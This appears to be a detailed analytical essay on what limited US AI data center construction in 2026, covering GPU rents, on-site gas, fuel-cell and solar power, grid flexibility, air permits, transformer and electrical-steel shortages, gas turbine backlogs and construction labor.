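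The price levels are also hard to reconcile. Parekh gives $6.53 an hour as the market rate for an H200 in late November. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed H100 rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The H200's extra memory can hardly explain a gap that wide, so it is safer to follow one index over time than to compare two. S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices for four Nvidia chips on December 1, according to 吳's *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026). These prices may eventually settle such questions, but they have no history yet.

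Slower spending by customers is one possible cause of the cooling. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that spending on AI has slowed sharply even though use has surged, because competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, along with cheaper open models, has cut the price of AI output so much. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Borrowing costs were also rising. Phillips concludes that the gap between the cost of providing AI and what customers pay for it is widening. However, he compares the rent on a chip with the price of a unit of output, which doesn't account for software improvements that let each chip produce more units.

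A shortage of money or customers would produce falling rents, unsold servers and slower spending. These signs are only weak evidence that either shortage had replaced chips as the bottleneck by the end of 2026, because they had lasted less than two months and rents were still well above their August level.

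## Whether data centers can do without the grid

If developers can generate their own electricity as fast as they can get chips, the grid's problems make AI computing more expensive without limiting how much of it they can build. CSIS treats a shortage on the grid as a shortage of power for AI. Patel, however, thinks developers can bypass the grid with equipment that utilities would consider wasteful, and that the inefficiency is acceptable.

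Epoch AI, which in 2024 expected power to be the first limit, has moved toward his view. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Ho, Edelman, You and Denain, December 2025) argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and Ostrovsky made a similar case for the institute in July 2026. American power generation hasn't grown in decades, but neither has demand, and prices have stayed roughly flat after inflation, so the lack of growth doesn't prove that the country can't build. Energy also costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. The point about cost is stronger, because flat prices in a period of flat demand are weak evidence of how fast supply can grow.

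Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated on the data center's side of the utility meter. Some data centers that use it have no grid connection. Others run on their own plant until the utility connects them and then keep it as backup, as xAI did with its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. Still others are connected to the grid but may draw only part of the power they need from it.

### What expensive power adds to the cost of a chip

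Patel estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of owning and running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Each H100 requires 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling, so the extra 10 cents implies a starting price of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

1.7 kilowatts × $0.06 = $0.10 an hour

The calculation is right for a large buyer with cheap power. If electricity starts at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, doubling its price adds 17 cents an hour per chip. At 15 cents, the low end of Ostrovsky's range for average American prices since 2000, doubling adds 26 cents, or 18 percent of the chip's hourly cost.

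Patel also says that a power plant costing $3,500 per kilowatt, instead of $1,500 for an efficient gas plant, adds only a few cents an hour. A site needs roughly 2 kilowatts of generating capacity for each H100, including some spare generators, so the more expensive plant costs about $4,000 more per chip. The added hourly cost depends on how long the owner has to pay that off.

| Time to pay off the plant | Added cost per hour, no interest | Added cost per hour, 10% interest |
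|---|---|---|
| 5 years, like the chip | 9 cents | 12 cents |
| 20 years | 2 cents | 5 cents |

Patel's "few cents" is correct if the plant keeps earning money long after the first chips are gone. A less efficient plant also burns more gas, which adds another 2 cents an hour if the plant is 30 percent less efficient than a good one and gas costs $4 per million BTU. The worst of these cases comes to 14 cents an hour, a tenth of the chip's cost. At the time, AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent an H100.

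A year's delay costs a developer much more than the added expense of an off-grid power plant. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a plant for a gigawatt of off-grid servers would cost about $5 billion, roughly $2.6 billion more than the efficient gas plant a grid would need to supply them. At a rent of $10 billion a year, the developer earns back the difference by opening about three months sooner, before counting running costs.

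Holbrook and colleagues go further, claiming that an AI company can pay for the whole plant with 20 days of revenue because a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year. No company's accounts show revenue per gigawatt close to that. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. In March, Patel had estimated its computing capacity at 2 to 2.5 GW and expected 5 to 6 GW by December, so it was probably earning between $11 billion and $34 billion per gigawatt. Some of that capacity trains models and earns nothing directly, but the gap is still large. The case for on-site power doesn't depend on the higher figure, since ordinary rent would cover the plant in six months.

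The cost argument depends on chips staying expensive. Patel puts energy at 10 to 15 percent of a cluster's cost and thinks its share could reach 30 percent if companies switch to cheaper custom chips and Nvidia's profit margins fall.

### The choice of generator

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) compares the main kinds of generator. The table gives its figures from December 2025, except that the cost of combined-cycle plants is Patel's and their delivery date is from September 2026.

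| Generator | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Installation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | About 400 MW per gas turbine | $1,500 | First delivery slots after 2030 | 2 years or more |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for large ones |
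| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Not given | Weeks |

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. It turns more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, but it takes longer to get and build than the other options.

An aircraft-derived turbine is essentially a jet engine mounted on the ground. It reaches full power in 5 to 10 minutes, so it makes good backup once the data center is connected to the grid. But it loses output in hot weather, and the factories that make it are heavily booked. xAI avoided the wait by renting small industrial turbines that fit on trucks.

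Data centers can generate power with piston engines, which work like those in cars and ships. Utilities rarely want them, so data centers face less competition for them than for turbines, and by September 2026 orders had shifted heavily toward them. They cope well with heat and dust, but a large site needs hundreds. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500. If they all run continuously and each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the maintenance crew has to do more than 40 services a week.

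Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They are about as efficient as a combined-cycle plant and emit very little pollution apart from carbon dioxide. But the cells wear out in five or six years, and at the end of 2025 the largest plants in operation produced only tens of megawatts. Google is putting 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. In March, Patel cited ship engines as the power source for a New Jersey data center that Nebius was building for Microsoft. By September, after permit delays, Nebius had replaced the planned engines with 328 MW of fuel cells.

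Solar panels with batteries need no gas and no air permit for burning it. The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries since June 2025. It had power 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, supplying a gigawatt around the clock takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels and, at the Sparks ratio of batteries to panels, about 21 gigawatt-hours of batteries. That is possible where land is plentiful, but nobody has run an off-grid site of that size this way.

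### Spare generators and lower uptime

The American grid supplies power 99.93 percent of the time, according to Pandey and colleagues, which means about six hours of outages a year. A data center that leaves the grid has to rely on one plant instead of the grid's thousands of generators. Suppliers recommend that the plant have enough capacity to keep the data center running if one unit suddenly breaks down while another is out for maintenance.

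For a site that needs 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues describe a fleet of 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 run at about 80 percent of full power and three are spares. If one fails, the other running engines raise their output slightly. The fleet's rated capacity is 43 percent more than the site needs. Bigger fleets need proportionally fewer spares. At the Shackelford County site, 2.3 GW of engines supply 1.4 GW of servers, but most of the difference is for cooling on hot days, and only 10 to 17 percent is for breakdowns and maintenance.

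Large turbines lose much of their price advantage off the grid because the site needs spares. A 1,000 MW site can run on three 400 MW turbines, but it has to buy five to have one spare for breakdowns and one for maintenance. At $1,500 per kilowatt, the five cost $3 billion. Engines with 17 percent spare capacity would cost about $2.2 billion. A developer could instead back up the large turbines with smaller ones, batteries or a grid connection, though each adds expense or delay.

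The other way to save money is to accept more outages. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* says even the lowest grade of conventional data center should be available 99.671 percent of the time, but argues that speed and scale matter more than perfect uptime at AI sites. Meta aims for only 99 percent at many of the AI data centers it builds itself, and leaves out backup generators. Training software already has to cope with interruptions because large groups of AI chips break down often. Patel says about 15 percent of newly installed Blackwells have to be removed for repair or reseating.

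At a rent of $10 billion a year per gigawatt, raising uptime from 99 to 99.9 percent avoids 79 hours of downtime a year, worth $90 million. Backup generators cost about $1 billion per gigawatt, so they would take 11 years to pay for themselves, longer than the five years Patel uses to cost the chips. At the $100 billion a year that Holbrook and colleagues claim, the same hours would be worth $900 million and the generators would pay for themselves in little over a year. Many operators are choosing less backup, although they should be buying more if computing earns that much.

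Even a plant with enough spare generators can have trouble keeping its power steady. In a training run, thousands of chips start and stop work together. At Colossus 1, this made demand jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and xAI added 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Plants that rely on fuel cells, solar panels or batteries also have trouble with short circuits, because a circuit breaker needs a surge of current to trip. Engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current, but these other sources can supply only 1.2 to 2 times theirs, which may be too little. Developers can add spinning machines called synchronous condensers to supply the surge.

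### Flexible demand

A data center can also stay on the grid and use less power in the few hours when demand is highest. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the grid could take if it did this. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in the 22 largest American grid areas, which cover about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. They added an imaginary load to each area that ran constantly but was cut back whenever total demand would have passed the area's previous seasonal peak. They then increased the load until the cuts reached 0.25 percent of the electricity it would have used in a year without them.

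The study found room for 76 GW of new load without new power plants. A 0.25 percent cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though in practice the cuts would be partial and last longer. If construction grows steadily, SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about 72 GW of new data centers in 2027 and 2028 combined, so 76 GW would cover roughly two years of building.

The 76 GW is best read as an upper limit for that amount of cutting. The method doesn't account for whether transmission lines could carry the power to the data centers. It also assumes that plants which met a peak in August can produce as much in April, when many are closed for maintenance. Ostrovsky accepts the figure but adds that if flexibility were easy, data centers would already be using it. Patel's estimate is higher, at 200 GW, because he counts new batteries and plants that run only at peak times. He admits that the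 regulation would be difficult.

Data centers can afford the cuts, but getting grid operators to count on them is harder. Losing 0.25 percent of a year costs $25 million per gigawatt in rent, while a six-month delay costs $5 billion. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* blames utilities for planning as if every data center will run at full power when the grid is most strained. Without an enforceable contract, a utility has some reason to plan this way, because a data center that doesn't cut its power use as promised on a freezing morning could cause a blackout. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexibility could free tens of gigawatts but expect commercial and regulatory problems to keep adoption slow.

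Texas has begun to set conditions on data centers that draw power from a neighboring plant. In May 2026, its regulators approved a deal that lets a 760 MW data center in Freestone County use power from an existing 1,099 MW gas plant beside it. According to ERCOT, the two such deals approved by then require the data center to cut its demand or switch to backup power when ordered, and the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. These terms protect other customers in an emergency, but they don't show how often a data center would accept cuts, and one with backup generators may not have to stop computing at all.

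### Permits, pipelines and failed projects

A plant that burns gas needs an air permit, which regulators base on how much the plant would pollute if it ran at full power all year. For most on-site gas plants, the strictest federal review starts at 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that well-controlled generators emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would reach that limit at about 259 MW. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal standards, the limit is 25 tons, or about 26 MW at the same rate. A developer can stay under the limit by agreeing to run the generators for fewer hours, but that is difficult for a data center that operates around the clock.

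The developers of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico split its power supply into two plants and applied for permits just below the 250-ton line for each. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, and they proposed to cap it at 248.9. The state considered limits so close to the line unenforceable, so the developers lowered both to 245. After some 7,155 public comments and plans for a hearing, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent. In August the state's supreme court suspended the new permit process, and in September it refused to lift the suspension.

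Other developers choose their state with permits in mind. xAI put Colossus 2 in Tennessee and its power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi classed the turbines as temporary, which let them run for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging this in federal court. Mississippi has since approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Building power plants this quickly can harm people who live nearby. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply near Colossus 1 after xAI installed turbines there.

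Gas is plentiful, but a site needs a pipeline with spare capacity and a contract for firm delivery. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026 but still had no approved route by then. The builder now promises February 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the first gas in April or May, and enough for the full 2.45 GW only in mid-2028. Building a pipeline is easier in Texas because one that stays within the state needs far fewer federal approvals.

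Permits can make a project look more advanced than it is. A 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee, without having to prove that it had a customer, funding or gas. The Nexus Hubbard campus has applied for permits for 5,230 MW of generators but has a gas contract for only about 750 MW.

Other projects stop because they can't get financing. Lenders want the project to have a customer, and customers want a believable schedule, but the developer can't offer that schedule until it has money for equipment deposits. Some firm turbine orders have ended up on the resale market after the projects they were for failed. Turbines were still scarce on that market. In the clearest public case, a place in the delivery queue sold for 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included.

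### Orders and running plants

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter. At Shackelford County's ratio of generators to servers, those 75 GW would support about 46 GW of critical IT power. Microsoft had signed for more than 5 GW of generating capacity in 2026, and Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies, had ordered gas turbines for off-grid use.

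Much less on-site capacity was running. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to supply about 3 GW of critical IT power by the end of 2026, though the same article elsewhere describes the 3 GW as already operating. Either way, it is less than a tenth of American AI capacity. The grid supplied nearly all of the growth up to then, so the rapid building of 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence that developers can do without the grid.

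The IEA is more skeptical than SemiAnalysis. In its 2026 data, 70 GW of on-site capacity was proposed at data centers but only 5.6 GW was under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the slow progress to technical and financial hurdles, including rapid swings in AI demand. Both counts can be right, because a company can order engines long before it breaks ground, but they lead to different expectations for the next two years.

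SemiAnalysis forecasts that well over half of new data centers will use on-site power from 2028. That is a larger share than Patel expected in March, when he said on-site plants would power about half of new capacity by the end of the decade. Half of the additions that the firm's forecast implies for 2028 would be about 21 GW, seven times the total capacity expected to run on on-site power at the end of 2026. The equipment on order could supply this much if most of it arrives on time and the sites get their permits and gas. If the grid has no spare firm capacity by then, a developer whose own plant is late may have no other source of power.

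## Turbines, transformers, electrical steel and construction workers

Every power plant needs generators, transformers and people to install them, whether it feeds the grid or stands beside a data center. Nearly all of this equipment contains steel, and the United States has plenty of ordinary steel. The shortages are in a few specialized goods that few factories can make, and possibly in skilled workers.

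### Ordinary steel and electrical steel

The frame of a data center uses the same beams and columns as a large warehouse. *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon, 2026) puts American spending on data center construction, excluding chips, at $75 billion a year in July 2026. If a tenth of that paid for structural steel at $4,000 a tonne installed, it would buy only about 1.9 million tonnes a year, a little over 2 percent of the roughly 80 million tonnes that American mills produce. The actual share is probably lower than a tenth, since most of the money goes to electrical and cooling equipment.

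Transformers need even less steel by weight. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, count 1,030 tonnes of steel per gigavolt-ampere (GVA, roughly a gigawatt) in an ordinary transformer and 446 tonnes in the type used inside data centers. Suppose the power passes through three ordinary transformers, one each at the power plant, a substation and the data center.

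1,030 + 1,030 + 446 = about 2,500 tonnes per gigawatt

The 84 GW that SemiAnalysis expects American data centers to add in 2030 would then need about 210,000 tonnes of steel, a quarter of one percent of national output.

A large part of a transformer's steel has to be electrical steel. The core carries a magnetic field that reverses direction 120 times a second on the American grid, and each reversal wastes some energy as heat. A large transformer with a core of ordinary steel would waste far more power than one with electrical steel, and would overheat. To reduce the loss, mills add silicon to electrical steel, then roll and heat it so that its crystals line up in one direction. They make it in sheets about a quarter of a millimeter thick, with a coating that stops stray currents from flowing between them.

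### How a large transformer is made

The biggest transformers weigh about 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Engineers design each one for a particular place on the grid. Gordon notes that every utility orders equipment to its own specifications, so factories can't make long runs of identical units or keep many in stock.

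Workers cut the electrical steel into strips and stack thousands of them to form the core, overlapping the corners so that the magnetic field can cross the joints easily. Others make the coils by winding paper-wrapped copper around a cylinder by hand, adding spacers to let cooling oil through. One large coil can take weeks, and a small tear in the paper can cause a short circuit years later, so a factory can't easily speed up winding by hiring beginners.

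A crane lowers the finished coils over the core. The assembly then spends days in a vacuum oven to dry its paper insulation, which insulates poorly when damp. The paper shrinks as it dries, so workers have to tighten the coils again before sealing the assembly in a steel tank and filling the tank with oil.

Engineers at the factory then test the transformer. They apply more than its normal voltage, apply pulses that imitate lightning, and run it under load until its temperature settles. If it fails, workers have to drain and open the tank, and may have to rewind a coil. If it passes, it usually ships without its oil and outer fittings, and a crew reassembles it on site.

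These steps have changed little. Over four years, however, typical lead times rose from about six months to more than two years, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). Most of the added time must therefore be spent waiting for a place in the factory or for materials. A factory can handle more orders only if it adds winding stations, ovens and test bays, and people who know how to use them.

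### One American maker of electrical steel

Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American company that makes the grain-oriented steel used in transformer cores. It makes the steel at plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. Its chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, told S&P Global (2021) that the previous owner, AK Steel, had been ready to close the main plant, Butler Works, before Cleveland-Cliffs bought AK Steel.

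The US military has a five-year contract with Cleveland-Cliffs worth up to $400 million. It awarded the contract without competition because there was no other domestic producer, according to SteelOrbis' *Cleveland-Cliffs wins US defense contract worth $400 million* (2026). AIST's *The Defense Logistics Agency Makes US$400 Million Supply Agreement With Cleveland-Cliffs* (2026) reports that the contract covers up to 53,000 short tons. That is about $7,500 a ton, several times the price of ordinary sheet steel.

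The quality of domestic electrical steel may be as much of a problem as the quantity. Alimento (2026) argues in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* that it is the wrong kind for the transformers the country needs. Gordon also wants the government to support investment in higher grades and a second producer.

A long dispute over efficiency rules gave steelmakers and transformer factories a reason not to expand. In January 2023 the Department of Energy proposed a rule that would have pushed most manufacturers toward cores of amorphous metal, which wastes less power than grain-oriented steel. The final rule, issued in April 2024, allowed much more use of grain-oriented steel and gave manufacturers until 2029 to comply. R Street Institute's *The Transformer Shortage Has a Washington Backstory* argues that anyone planning a multimillion-dollar expansion during those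 years had good reason to wait. The department was reconsidering the 2024 rule in August 2026, according to McCormick (2026), in *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential*, so the uncertainty continues.

Japanese and South Korean mills also sell electrical steel in the United States, despite a 25 percent tariff dating from Donald Trump's first term. Asian producers can avoid that tariff by selling to Mexico and Canada, where manufacturers shape the steel into cores for American buyers, Manufacturing Dive reports. Trump doubled the general steel tariff to 50 percent in June 2025. According to Gordon, tariffs had by December 2026 raised the prices of imported transformers and of the electrical steel and copper that American factories need to make transformers.

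Electrical steel is not scarce everywhere. Magnetics Magazine's *Price War in Grain-Oriented Electrical Steel Ripples Through Producers* describes mills competing on price. The best grades may still be tight, but much of the American shortage seems to come from tariffs and the lack of a second domestic mill. Lower tariffs could relieve that part of the shortage well before anyone could build a new mill.

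### Waiting for transformers

The longest waits are for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's electricity for long-distance transmission. They take 144 weeks on average, compared with 128 for large power transformers in general, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that step-up transformers take three to four years, up from about 18 months historically. Switchgear, which disconnects faulty circuits, arrives sooner, with an average wait of 44 weeks in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

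Demand for step-up transformers nearly tripled between 2019 and 2025, according to Fortune. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, says it increased by 274 percent, which would mean it almost quadrupled. Demand probably rose to 274 percent of its old level, which would match Fortune's figure. Dunlop also reports that demand for substation transformers rose 116 percent and that prices rose roughly 80 percent in five years.

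American factories can't meet demand, so about 80 percent of large high-voltage transformers are imported, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. Mexico supplied 39 percent of high-voltage transformer imports in 2024, according to Manufacturing Dive.

Several manufacturers are expanding in the United States. Hitachi Energy plans to double its American output of small and medium-sized power transformers with a factory in Mississippi (Walton 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). The factory will cost $528 million and start production in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski 2026). Its largest transformers will handle 160 megavolt-amperes each, so eight of them, not counting spares, could supply a gigawatt of servers plus cooling and losses. Siemens Energy is aiming for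 new American capacity by 2027, but RMI, an energy research group, says manufacturers remain fairly cautious because they remember earlier booms.

RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* finds that recent investment has gone mostly into final assembly and done little to increase the supply of specialized steel, copper and aluminum. More assembly plants could therefore leave manufacturers competing for the same steel. RMI also reports that factories struggle to find and keep skilled workers. Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030.

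Yao and Dvorkin estimate how much grid equipment the country will need by 2030, including replacements for old units, convert this into tonnes of material, and compare the tonnage with what equipment makers are likely to get. If demand grows fast, the country will be short of about 270 GVA of equipment, or 28.5 percent of what it needs. Most of the shortfall is in equipment such as inverters and backup power supplies. Tuddenham puts the shortfall in transformers at almost 15 percent, or about 25 percent if trade is badly disrupted. With modest growth in demand, there would be enough transformers.

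In Yao and Dvorkin's calculation, copper runs out first, starting in 2027, and steel follows. The result for steel is hard to believe. If the gap of 270 GVA is 28.5 percent of the total need, that need is about 950 GVA. If every piece of equipment used as much steel as a solar inverter, the heaviest user in the study at 2,640 tonnes per GVA, the total would be 2.5 million tonnes, or about 3 percent of one year's American steel output. Yao and Dvorkin estimate supplies from how industries currently divide up materials, so they probably underestimate how much equipment makers could get by outbidding other users. They also count steel as a single material, which hides the scarcity of electrical steel. Because manufacturers publish so little about factory capacity, they use materials as a stand-in for it, though factory capacity is probably the tighter limit.

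AI companies can outbid almost anyone for available transformers. A large one costs millions of dollars, whereas a gigawatt of computing rents for about $27 million a day. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium and doubts that a small utility can compete with a large data center company. But outbidding utilities doesn't always help, because a data center on the grid also depends on the utility's own equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say utilities often delay promised connections because they can't get large transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers sooner.

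### Why large gas turbines are scarce

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all three have years of orders waiting. The table combines backlogs from Jaffe (2026) with what the companies have said about delivery.

| Maker | Orders waiting, August 2026 | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | Taking reservations for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Booked out until fiscal 2028, with 2029 and 2030 filling quickly |
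| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | Full through 2030 |

SemiAnalysis's June 2026 estimate of three to four years may already be too low for the largest gas turbines. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, puts their lead time at more than five years in *5-year waits and rising costs*. Mitsubishi also says five years, in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). But a buyer who gets one of Siemens Energy's remaining places for 2029 would wait about three years.

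Noble says manufacturers need more castings, factory space and workers, and that the technology is not the obstacle. The hardest castings to make are the turbine blades closest to the flame, where the gas is hot enough to melt the metal. The blades survive because cool air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the outside.

To make such a blade, a foundry pours a nickel alloy into a mold around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels. It cools the metal slowly from one end, so that the crystals grow along the length of the blade or the whole blade forms a single crystal. Workers then dissolve the core and inspect the blade for flaws, because a blade that breaks at full speed can wreck the turbine. Few foundries can do this work, and many of the same suppliers serve jet engines, so power companies compete with airlines for parts, as Megaproject (2025)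 reported. Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could lower quality and shorten the life of the parts.

Expanding has also hurt turbine makers before. American power companies ordered huge numbers of turbines around 2000, and when that boom collapsed, the industry had far more capacity than it needed. US orders then averaged less than 10 GW a year for two decades before jumping to 51 GW in 2025, according to Luckow's *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (2026). Noble's figure for 2025 is 43 GW. If manufacturers built enough factories to meet Luckow's figure every year and orders fell back to the old average, four-fifths of that capacity would stand idle. In 2018, GE wrote off $23 billion, mostly because of a power business it had bought three years earlier. It also cut 12,000 jobs, according to abhayterminal, in *Gas Turbines*, an investor's newsletter.

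GE Vernova, which took over GE's turbine business, has only recently become more willing to expand. In late 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for producing more than 20 GW a year, Utility Dive reported. By July 2026 the company planned to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 (GE Vernova, 2026). Even so, if it makes 20 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, it will produce 111 GW from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, 5 GW less than customers had already ordered or reserved. This is consistent with the 2031 delivery date in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The company has yet to reach its first target, and in the second quarter of 2026 it shipped only 3 GW while signing up another 20 GW.

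Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world ordered 110 GW of turbines in 2025 but could make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Luckow expects capacity to grow by about 30 percent by 2030, which would bring it to between 78 and 91 GW a year. Waits will keep getting longer if orders stay at their 2025 level, but Wood Mackenzie expects orders to peak in 2026. Noble thinks demand is more durable than it was around 2000 because it comes from factories, electrification and the replacement of old plants as well as data centers.

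Prices have also risen sharply, from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to Noble. He calls this the price of turbines, but it must be for whole plants, because Wood Mackenzie expects the turbine alone to cost $600 per kilowatt in 2027. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the 1.6 GW of generation for a gigawatt of servers costs $4.8 billion, still less than a tenth of the cost of the data center. Higher prices alone are therefore unlikely to stop AI companies from buying turbines.

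Some buyers order turbines before they have a customer because the wait is so long. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a contract to sell their power to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. Others use engines and fuel cells, which they can get sooner. By Luckow's count, gas projects now planned in North America will add 85 GW by 2030. SemiAnalysis expects American data centers to add about that much in 2030 alone, so large turbines can't supply the whole build-out.

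### How many workers it would take

About 5,000 people worked at the same time on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take roughly 420,000 workers.

5,000 ÷ 1.2 × 100 = about 417,000

This is a rough upper estimate for the construction sites alone. A site needs its full crew for only part of the job, and workers can move to the next site when their part is finished. Builders also get faster with practice. SemiAnalysis does not expect 100 GW a year by 2030, either. Its forecast implies 88,000 workers in 2026 and 350,000 in 2030, if each site takes about a year and keeps a full crew throughout. But Abilene's ratio leaves out most of the people who build power lines and make the equipment, so the whole build-out needs more workers than the sites do.

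Data center sites would need about 350,000 workers in 2030, only around 4 percent of the roughly 8 million people employed in American construction. Assuming four in ten workers on a site are electricians, the sites would need about 35,000 electricians in 2026 and 140,000 in 2030. The 2030 figure is a much larger share of the trade, 17 percent of the roughly 800,000 electricians in the country today. An apprenticeship takes four to five years, so most of the electricians who qualify by 2030 have already started training or must start soon.

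In *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, Killian (2026) warned in June that a shortage of skilled workers could slow construction even though billions are available to pay for it. The Week's October round-up also listed worker shortages among the problems facing billion-dollar projects. These reports are weak evidence that labor limits AI, because they don't show how many gigawatts the shortages have delayed.

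Data center developers can afford to pay construction workers well above the usual rate. Suppose each of the 4,200 workers per gigawatt costs $150,000 a year, including benefits. Doubling that would add about $630 million to a $50 billion project, which the developer would earn back by opening less than a month sooner. High pay can draw electricians away from housing, factories and utilities, so a national shortage may hold up those projects first. This could still hurt AI if utilities take longer to build substations and power lines for data centers.

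Factory-built modules reduce the number of people needed on site because they arrive with the equipment already mounted and tested, so the crew connects whole units instead of wiring every electrical room and fitting every pipe in place. Factory workers repeat the same tasks indoors and don't have to live near a remote site. But some of the work only moves to the factory, and Noble and RMI both report that equipment factories are short of skilled workers too.

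A Nebius data center in New Jersey shows both the benefits and the limits of prefabrication. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the developer, DataOne, planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months with precast walls and prefabricated equipment. The shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries added two months, and installing and testing the electrical and cooling systems took longer still. The whole job took 10 to 11 months, which was fast by industry standards but well over twice as long as planned.

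### Local opposition and late projects

A developer with equipment and workers still needs permission to build. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to freeze new data center permits while officials study the effects on power supplies and the environment. At least four Indiana counties had already enacted such a freeze. That month, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban.

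Knuhtsen and colleagues think these measures have little effect on the build-out. Developers had planned less than 5 MW in Maine, and the four Indiana counties had no data centers. Developers have withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states, but nearly all were early plans without equipment orders or a grid connection. The argument is convincing for 2026 but less so for 2029 or 2030, because the sites for those years are at an early stage now, and a developer who loses one has to start again somewhere else.

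TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) notes that Bloomberg reported on April 1 that up to half of the American data centers planned for 2026 might be late or canceled. This was the most alarming estimate of delays, and it came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open during the year but found only 5 GW under construction. Other outlets soon ran headlines saying that half of all data centers had been canceled.

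Knuhtsen and colleagues say Sightline missed many projects that were being built. In their satellite data, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in their own buildings. They also say Sightline took optimistic announcements at face value. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no construction. By their estimate, a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so a newcomer's promise to open within a year was unrealistic.

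Their reply is persuasive about the headline number, though they sell a competing forecast and mock their rivals throughout. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (June 2026) argued that delays were real and that investors had not yet felt most of the cost. SynMax's satellite data had also shown that data centers were being built five months faster than before. Both can be true, because a project can be built faster than earlier ones and still miss the date its owner promised investors.

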